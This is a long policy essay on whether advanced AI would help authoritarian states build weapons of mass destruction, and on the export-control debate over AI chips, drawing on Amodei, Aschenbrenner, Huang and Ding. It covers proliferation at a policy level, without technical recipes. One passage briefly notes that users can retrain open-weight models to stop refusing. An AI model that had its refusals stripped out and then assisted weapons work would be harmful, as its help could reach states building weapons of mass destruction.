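# Authoritarian states, advanced AI and the spread of weapons development

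## What weapons programmes need and where advanced AI enters

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. States have built almost all of them, mostly in secret, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. An authoritarian government might use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to build such weapons, to improve conventional arms such as missiles, drones and submarines, or to develop strategic weapons that nobody has yet. Other countries could unintentionally help, because their companies sell the chips that AI runs on, publish some of the models and sometimes lose secrets to spies.

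Advanced AI could matter a great deal to a weapons programme that is short of knowledge, but much less to one that is short of uranium. It could change how hard weapons of mass destruction are to make, or how easily outsiders can detect the programmes. Control over the spread of these weapons depends on both, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

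### The inputs of a weapons programme

A programme begins with a political decision, and most states that could build a nuclear weapon have never decided to. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* lists Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among the countries that never got past exploring the idea, apparently because they lacked a clear motive. Even a willing government can move slowly. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, describes how American physicists could not at first interest their armed services in nuclear fission, and how President Roosevelt gave his initial approval only in October 1941, after three scientific committees had studied the question.

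Weapons programmes also need money. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest open route to one nuclear bomb a year would cost about $200 million in 1993 prices, and that a larger clandestine programme would cost ten to fifty times as much, with no assurance of success. A large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million, and a substantial chemical one tens of millions. Most of the difference comes from materials and equipment. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take costly plants to make, and the Office considered obtaining these materials the greatest single obstacle for most countries. Biological and chemical programmes can get what they need more easily because much of it is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

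A lack of expert knowledge that can be written down seems rarely to have stopped a state from developing weapons. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons background to produce a credible nuclear weapon design from unclassified sources alone. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they produced only a design, and a weapons programme also has to build the weapon.

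Designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this knowledge is so important that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory, because the design work there would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

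Dennis adds that when the United States opened Livermore as a second weapons laboratory in 1952, it gave the designers there all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. The evidence is imperfect because they were also trying novel designs. The Soviet case is perhaps better evidence. Soviet scientists had plans from a spy inside the American project but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Past biological weapons programmes had similar difficulties. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper, which seems right, given that determined states have generally succeeded.

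The Office of Technology Assessment held that a state can field a workable first nuclear weapon without a nuclear test. But Dennis doubts that a state would know whether its weapon worked if it had never tested, and thinks a test is necessary to convince others. Whether or not it tests, a state with a working prototype still has to produce the weapon in quantity, fit it to a missile or an aircraft, and keep it usable in storage. For biological weapons, the congressional study regarded these late stages as the main challenge.

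Secrecy makes every part of a weapons programme more expensive. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its nuclear programme before 1991, ten to twenty times the cost of a minimal one, partly to hide it. For a while, Western intelligence missed a large part of the programme.

### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), by May 2026 the leading ones could search and summarise large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help a user plan a project with many steps, though their performance was uneven. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it produces the right outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

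Compute is processing power, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of it. Running one copy takes far less, but the need grows with the number of copies, so a ministry that wanted thousands working on a missile problem would need a data centre as well as the model's weights.

Many leading AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Users can then train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Even when a strong model's weights are closed, another developer can reproduce part of its ability through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers.

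Narrow predictive tools matter here as well as chatbots. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) distinguish chatbots from these tools, which learn one well-defined task from curated and often proprietary data. A state with an old weapons programme has records that no public model was trained on, and it could in principle train a narrow tool on them.

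### What AI can supply and what it cannot

A useful rule from Bajema and Zarka is that AI acts directly on a weapons programme only where somebody has turned part of the work into data or put a machine under digital control. Applying this rule to the ten inputs gives roughly the following results.

| Input | What AI might supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Estimates of cost, time and risk | The will to start and to go on |
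| Money | Savings on staff and failed attempts | The budget |
| Materials | More efficient planning | The materials themselves |
| Equipment | Design and control software | Machines and buildings |
| Expert knowledge | Published science, explained on demand | Results that remain secret |
| Tacit knowledge | Advice when something goes wrong (disputed) | Practised hands |
| Testing | Simulation in place of some trials | Physical proof that a new device works |
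| Production | Process control and fault-finding | The factory |
| Delivery | Engineering and guidance software | Finished missiles and aircraft |
| Secrecy | Fewer people and fewer visible trials | A way to make a large plant vanish |

Most of the disagreement concerns tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think that language models may make it less of a barrier by guiding less experienced staff through work that once needed veterans. They also note that this can happen without any company intending it. Firms improve their models' abilities in mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for them, and the models gain competence relevant to weapons as a result.

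Montgomery expects the net effect of new technologies on nuclear proliferation to be small. After getting access to a technology, he argues, a programme still has to put it to use and rebuild existing systems around it, while other states respond with export controls, sabotage and better monitoring. Complexity and bad management also defeat many programmes. Allison and Herzog answer that AI differs from the hardware in past cases, since it is a general commercial product and most states will already have people who know how to use it.

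An example in Dennis gives some support to the view that tacit knowledge need not stay tacit. When biologists first adopted the polymerase chain reaction, now a routine way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. But the machine would not have been developed without a large civilian market, and no such market exists for the steps specific to weapons.

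The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a few experienced weapons scientists could greatly speed up a foreign nuclear programme, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work. An AI model might provide some of this guidance without teaching anyone a manual skill. The same study found that first-generation nuclear weapons do not require high-performance computers, so if AI helps a programme build its first bomb, it probably helps through judgement rather than calculation.

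### Speed, reach and concealment

AI could help a state build weapons in three ways. It may increase speed, so that the state gets the same weapon sooner. It may extend the state's reach, so that it can make a weapon it otherwise could not. Or it may aid concealment, by leaving fewer people, purchases and tests for others to notice. These effects need to be assessed separately, because an AI system could have a large effect of one kind and almost none of another.

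Speed matters even if the state would have had the weapon anyway, because it leaves everybody else less time to respond. Dennis values delay because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure a chance to work, and a programme that finishes in four years instead of eight leaves half as long for either. Bajema and Zarka discuss nuclear weapons under the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which in these terms means speed without reach. Their overall finding, from a survey, interviews and a workshop with specialists, is that AI does not yet constitute a revolution in the spread of WMD. They relied on expert opinion about the next five to ten years because hardly any historical cases exist to measure.

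Reach is harder to establish, because one would have to show that the state could not have made the weapon by other means, given enough time. The record of human assistance also gives some reason for caution. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan, working from stolen European plans, took six years to complete its uranium enrichment design, while countries that developed simpler designs of their own took two on average. The stolen plans were too complex for Pakistan's industry. An AI system that recommended the most advanced method to a country with a weak industrial base could delay it in the same way, although a good system would presumably take the country's circumstances into account.

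Allison and Herzog have analysed concealment in the most depth. They define a Relative Advantage Index as RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P(t) is a would-be proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. A positive index means the proliferator has the advantage. They set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with the detectors well ahead. P then follows an S-shaped curve, because commercial demand drives AI forward quickly until the technology matures. D improves in jumps, typically after a scandal such as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, and the proliferator can catch up between jumps.

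The numbers are judgements, and Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thought, not a forecast. It is useful mostly because it makes one examine the factors that affect P and D. Simulations can replace some tests, and AI can replace some specialists, whose recruitment a foreign intelligence service might notice. But both changes mostly affect the final design and assembly of a nuclear weapon, which can happen in small laboratories and was always hard to detect. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on the production of nuclear material, which requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions. AI does much less to hide these plants and emissions, and it also helps analysts search satellite images and trade records. Chemical weapons were already harder to monitor, because a weapons plant can look much like a civilian one.

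### Why findings about terrorists do not carry over to states

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an actor's chance, speed or cost of completing a task. Much of the public debate is about whether a chatbot could take a novice, perhaps a member of a terrorist group, further towards a weapon than an internet search would.

A state already has laboratories, salaried scientists and legal authority over its own territory, and it can buy a great deal through ordinary trade. As early as 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment described industrial microbiologists and chemical engineers as widely available. A model that raised a novice to the level of a competent graduate would not give such a state anything it lacks.

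States do not necessarily gain less from AI than novices do. A model that makes frequent mistakes may be useless to a novice, who cannot tell which answers are wrong, but quite valuable to a specialist, who can tell and has the equipment to check. Tests with novices are therefore weak evidence of how much a state would benefit, whether the results are reassuring or alarming. A defence ministry also generally wants an arsenal that is reliable, storable and under its control, whereas a terrorist group might settle for something crude that works once.

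Some of the literature puts terrorist groups and small pariah states in one category. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, calls both "rogue actors". This may be sensible for deciding who should not get AI chips, but it is a poor guide to uplift, since a small pariah state can have a nuclear arsenal and the staff who built it.

### Which states are authoritarian

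An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove its rulers through free elections and whose rulers face few independent checks. This definition covers both rivals and partners of the United States, and these countries have little else in common when it comes to AI and weapons.

China has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and its companies build frontier-class models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes its developers as competing on several fronts, driven partly by industry constraints and partly by Beijing's priorities. China already has a large, modern weapons complex, so the question is what AI adds to it. Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal and decades of weapons experience, but its AI sector lags. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006 and has little AI industry. Iran also has little AI industry, and Israel and the United States bombed facilities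 in its nuclear programme in 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are American partners that host or are building large data centres, and neither has a known nuclear weapons programme.

The states in this group that would gain most from help building a first nuclear weapon or a better one are mostly those least able to build a frontier model themselves. They would have to get one from abroad, by download, purchase, theft or distillation. China can build its own and has less to gain from such help, so measures that would hold back North Korea might have little effect on it.

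Authoritarian rule also affects how well a weapons programme runs. Montgomery cites research finding that regimes built around one ruler, except military ones, pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly. An AI model can give such a ruler's scientists better technical advice, but it is less clear that it would stop the ruler from setting rival teams against each other or leaving a favourite unsupervised.

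### Superweapons

The most far-reaching worry is about weapons that do not exist yet. A superweapon is a weapon or capability that would give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of advantage by whether the advantage would overcome nuclear deterrence, in which a state holds back from attacking because its victim could answer with nuclear weapons.

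A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons if it threatened their survival. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that threat too, and could dictate terms to everyone. The technologies that might give a state either advantage range from cyberweapons that disable a country's infrastructure to missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Depending on the technology, AI would matter either as a component of the weapon or as the means of inventing it.

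Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare highly capable AI to nuclear weapons. Schmidt and Wang are prominent backers of the idea with interests of their own. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is an AI entrepreneur who has since become chief AI officer at Meta. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) call the comparison highly debated and report that many people in the field think it distracts from nearer dangers. Boulanin and colleagues still expect that the countries best placed to exploit advanced AI would use it to develop or modernise their arsenals, a more modest claim that is much easier to accept.

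Nobody has built a superweapon with AI, so the case for expecting one rests on argument and analogy. A government may still act on that expectation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

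## The case for withholding advanced AI from authoritarian states

Some people who expect AI to lead to superweapons, or at least to much better conventional arms, think democracies should keep it from authoritarian states for as long as they can. This would mean refusing to sell those states AI chips, chipmaking machines or whole data centres, and preventing them from stealing or copying frontier models. The fullest case for this policy is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024.

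Amodei and Aschenbrenner both stand to gain if governments believe them. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so measures that slow them down help its business, and it has supplied its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on his thesis, as Lawfare noted at the time. But Anthropic's position also conflicts with some of its commercial interests. Nvidia, which designs the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China, is a major Anthropic investor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that it also turns away paying customers, refusing any firm in the world whose majority owner is based in China or another restricted region.

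### The premises

Neither author lays the case out formally, but one can reduce it to five premises:

1. Frontier AI will soon give whoever controls it decisive military power.
2. Rulers who face no internal checks are likelier than others to use that power for conquest or repression.
3. Because AI can help to build better AI, a lead may become permanent.
4. Withholding chips and models delays authoritarian states for long enough to matter.
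5. The costs of withholding are lower than the benefits.

Amodei describes advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works ten to a hundred times faster than people, and can carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. He thinks it could arrive within one or two years, but says it may take considerably longer. He doubts that other countries could defend themselves if one country's armed forces had such a system and no other country did. He worries most about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance of whole populations, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy.

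Aschenbrenner illustrates the military premise with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the war killed 292 people on the coalition side and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He reasons that if AI compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

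Weapons of mass destruction play a fairly small part in the case. Amodei discusses them mainly in connection with terrorists, and treats powerful states mainly as potential conquerors. Aschenbrenner links them to states more directly, noting that the US government says North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme but only a "limited ability" in genetic engineering. He asks what would happen if AI removed that limit, and thinks North Korea could simply steal a model unless American companies guard their weights better.

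The premise about rulers depends on the fact that repression has always needed police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Machines would not refuse, so a dictator who had enough of them would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Aschenbrenner adds that he is unsure whether democracies have the right values. He favours them because of that uncertainty and because they are better at finding and correcting their mistakes.

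A lead might become permanent because each generation of AI can help to design the next. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) connects this to chips, arguing that a laboratory with more of them can run more experiments and so find more ways to get better performance out of the same hardware.

Withholding advanced AI from authoritarian states only has to delay them. Amodei doesn't think the delay can last more than a few years, since China will eventually make its own chips, but he expects those years to be critical and would use part of them to work on safety. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Anthropic now hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Amodei regards chip controls as simple and effective. He rejects the argument that selling American chips to China would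 make it dependent on them, because China is determined to build its own industry regardless.

### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Democracies competitive in AI come next. He argues that they need AI tools to defend themselves, but that so few people can operate these tools that a government could bypass the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens.

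He ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres below the democracies. They cannot advance the frontier of AI, but they could seize the data centres and run the models in them. He ranks AI companies, including his own, last. They have the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

This ranking concerns who could use AI to dominate others, not whose weapons programme would gain most from it. North Korea barely appears in it, so a policy based on the ranking would concentrate on China. That makes sense for preventing a superweapon, but less sense for stopping a small state's biological weapons programme, which would probably gain more from a stolen or published model than from a shipment of chips.

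The ranking also has consequences for American partners such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which fit the description of undemocratic countries with large data centres. Amodei advises caution about putting very large data centres in such countries, although he sees some advantage in doing so if companies from democracies stay in control. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to keep its computing clusters at home, not "in dictatorships that offer easy money". Anthropic's 2026 paper focuses on China.

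### Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

In his essay, Amodei uses the comparison against a narrower claim by supporters of chip sales, that America wins when the rest of the world runs on its technology. He says this is like selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He seems right on that point, since a large market share does not make the seller safer if the buyer is an adversary who can use the goods against it.

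The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker as a description of the chips themselves. A nuclear weapon is a finished product with a single purpose, while an AI chip is a general input that can train a chatbot, analyse medical scans or help design a missile. The buyer needs engineers, data, electricity and time to get anything out of it, and would still need plutonium or enriched uranium to build a nuclear weapon, however many chips it had. A single chip does not change what a government can threaten, as a single warhead does. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the export controls were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that they have a better chance of stopping it from getting a million.

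Uranium enrichment equipment might be a better comparison. It also has civilian uses, and it provides the scarcest input to a nuclear programme, much as chips are, in Amodei's account, the scarcest input to an AI programme. Governments restrict this equipment, which suggests that a product need not be a weapon to be dangerous to sell. But they also distinguish between buyers and quantities, and they allow much nuclear trade under inspection. Nobody would sell North Korea even one warhead, so the North Korean comparison leaves no room for such distinctions.

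### Nuclear deterrence and the pace of military change

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to answer a drone invasion with a nuclear strike, so even a large lead in AI might not be decisive against it. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find ways to disable the deterrent. He also thinks an attacker could use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that there would be no clear moment for a nuclear response. Or it could invade with drones anyway, betting that no government would start a nuclear war over them. He is not sure of any of this, but says the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. Aschenbrenner is much more confident. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a country destroy its rival's military power, including its nuclear forces, without heavy losses.

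Amodei's version is reasonable as a precaution, but it supports only the premise that frontier AI might confer decisive power, while the case needs the premise that it will. The Gulf War does not establish that stronger premise, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Its defeat shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army, but very little about what it can do to a nuclear power.

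A country that leads in AI still has to turn its lead into weapons. Anthropic claims that a regime with a new capability, such as autonomous targeting or control of drone swarms, can field it "in weeks, not years". Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Ding allows that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development. But organisations still have to adapt. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's output.

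Ding's history is probably a better guide to drones than to hacking. A drone swarm needs factories, spare parts and trained units no matter how good its software is, while a spy agency can start using a model that finds flaws in computer systems almost as soon as it gets one. None of the earlier technologies Ding studied could do research, so new weapons may follow advanced AI faster than they followed those technologies.

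Defences might also keep up. Drones can fight drones, and a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them. Amodei answers that these defences will work only for countries with comparably powerful AI, so security will depend on the balance of power in AI, and he fears that self-improving AI will upset that balance. If he is right, India and Brazil are exposed to whichever country leads, including the United States. He wants a coalition of democracies to predominate, because even if several powers were equally matched, each could still repress its own people.

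### Whether democracies can be trusted with it

The premise about unchecked rulers is that they would use AI for both repression and conquest. There is good evidence that the Chinese government would use AI for repression, since it already does. The evidence for conquest is weaker, because a government's treatment of its own citizens does not by itself show what it intends towards other countries. Aschenbrenner concedes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", but he cites the party's record and its aims towards Taiwan, and thinks the danger too great for America to take the chance.

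Advanced AI is dangerous in the hands of any government, including a democratic one. Amodei accepts this, but argues that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would permit autonomous weapons, but with great caution and close oversight, because he fears that a handful of people could one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

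A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon soon tested these limits. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*, reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of US citizens. When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products within six months. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

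In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges found "ample support" for the label, with one dissenting. The company had nonetheless kept its ties to the security services after the original dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

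A senior Pentagon official told Gold that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". This is a serious argument, since in a democracy elected leaders arguably should decide how the army uses its tools. But then the limits have to come from the law, and Amodei doubts that existing law is adequate. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Going through the recordings used to take too much labour for this to be useful, but AI can now do that work. Amodei's case for trusting democracies therefore depends partly on safeguards that legislators have not yet written.

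Others distrust any small group that controls advanced AI. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts some restrictions for safety but opposes measures that "restrict access to advanced AI to the blessed few", on the ground that rule by a few unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off. Amodei could answer that the CCP is also a small, unelected group. This is fair if the only choice is who holds the power, but it does not help prevent a concentration of power among American officials and companies.

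### How long a lead would last and what it would buy

The value of withholding depends heavily on timing. If AI becomes decisive before China can make enough good chips itself, a delay of a few years might cover most of the dangerous period. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this period would fall between 2026 and 2030, and that China would probably catch up in chips within ten to fifteen years. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, as Ding thinks likely, the delay is worth much less, and the controls would have given China a stronger reason to build a supply chain that later controls could not affect.

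Ding also complains in ChinAI that the predicted date for transformative AI keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028. But a forecast that is off by a year or so may still be roughly right, and Amodei says he would refuse to sell chips to China even if transformative AI were much further away.

A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leading country uses it to take more care. Aschenbrenner imagines that country pausing for six months at a critical point to check that it can control its systems, which it could do without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how capable the technology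 is.

Amodei acknowledges a more immediate difficulty, which is that American companies are racing each other as well as China. He wants common legislation to restrain them, but reports that US policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals because AI is worth so much money. Without such legislation, the companies might use up the lead by developing AI faster. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions against later events and found a similar problem. The forecasts about computing and energy were more accurate than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security, but they loosened export controls and made commercial deals.

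### Whether aiming for predominance starts a race

Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to contain autocracies, and Aschenbrenner says that the free world must prevail. Such statements give the Chinese government a reason to speed up its own AI development, because it cannot tell whether democracies want a lead for defence or attack. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

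Several critics object to the adversarial framing of this case. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of national security "makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely to happen". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing of the situation is conducive to good outcomes". Ding likens Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, in which either America leads or authoritarian regimes set the rules, to the thinking of religious fanatics: "We are good, everyone else is evil." In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed an alliance of democracies that would wall itself off from autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

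Amodei replies that China would race anyway. AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that he does not see how anyone could persuade China's government to stop, or enforce the promise if it agreed. He favours talks, but told ChinaTalk that he expects them to achieve little without compelling evidence that AI endangers every country. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable while a few months of secret work could give one side a decisive lead. He would wait until the democracies were clearly winning, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted safety rules and limits on proliferation.

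This reply is convincing only if China was already racing as hard as it could. In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think it was. He wrote about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. A public American campaign for predominance might prompt China to race harder. He also admits that countries about to fall behind for good would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres first. His deal might come too late to prevent that, and China would have to trust the promises of a country it could no longer resist.

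Ding also argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, especially if governments later want to verify an agreement using devices built into the chips. He grants that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

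## The case for selling and sharing

Others want the United States to sell AI chips widely, including to China, and to let anyone download capable models, though few would sell everything to everyone. They think a country gains more influence by supplying the world's AI than by rationing it. Some worry more about one country or company keeping advanced AI for itself than about authoritarian states getting it.

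The best-known advocate of selling is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years and said of the Chinese, "although we compete against China, they're not our enemies". Nvidia has an obvious stake in selling, at least as large as Anthropic's on the other side. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities reportedly suspect of working for Beijing. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* notes that the allegations are unproven, and they have no bearing on whether his arguments are right. The Trump administration has accepted a good part of his case.

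### What the United States has allowed

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped sales to most countries. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, partly because it gave dozens of countries second-tier status. The department did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, in a package that tightened other controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

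US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be just weak enough to sell in China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory because nobody else wanted it, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). That summer the administration agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

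In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which stayed off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the formal terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now judges applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the rules against military use still apply.

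Few H200s reached China at first. By May 2026 the department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not delivered any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler apparently did not cause the delay, since three people told The Information that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

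Much of the delay came from Beijing, which was steering companies towards Chinese chips. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s but required each company to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says Nvidia gave no reason, and cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, far below the normal price. The count may be too high, or it may include chips that nobody had yet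 paid for.

### Dependence on American chips

Huang mainly argues that the United States benefits when the world's AI runs on American technology. *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (Ray Data Co, 2026), a set of notes on his April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that he cares more about the spread of that technology than about how many chips China has. He thinks earlier export restrictions caused America to lose the world's telecoms networks to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and he fears a repeat. He told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because other developers might then build for Huawei too (transcript in Ray Data Co, 2026).

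A government whose companies supply a rival's chips could also threaten to cut off the supply. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Calls Exporting AI Chips to China a National Security Risk* (2026), Amodei described this reasoning at Davos as a wish to "bind them into US supply chains", and answered that AI is too powerful to treat like telecoms equipment. Patel objected that selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not locked anyone in. Huang replied that computing is different, because programmers write software for one family of chips and are slow to leave it. In Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), he gives the examples of x86 and ARM, the chip designs used in most personal computers and phones, which have lasted for decades.

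He is probably right about programmers, but their habits don't give Washington much power over a weapons programme. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever the US government decides. The seller can withhold newer chips, repairs and software updates, so the buyer falls behind over several years, but a ministry that had already bought enough chips for a missile project could still finish it.

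American law still applies to some chips after delivery. Under the November 2026 rule, the owner of a data centre abroad may need new permission to start serving Chinese companies with chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Malaysian operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a good reason to comply, but the Chinese government does not.

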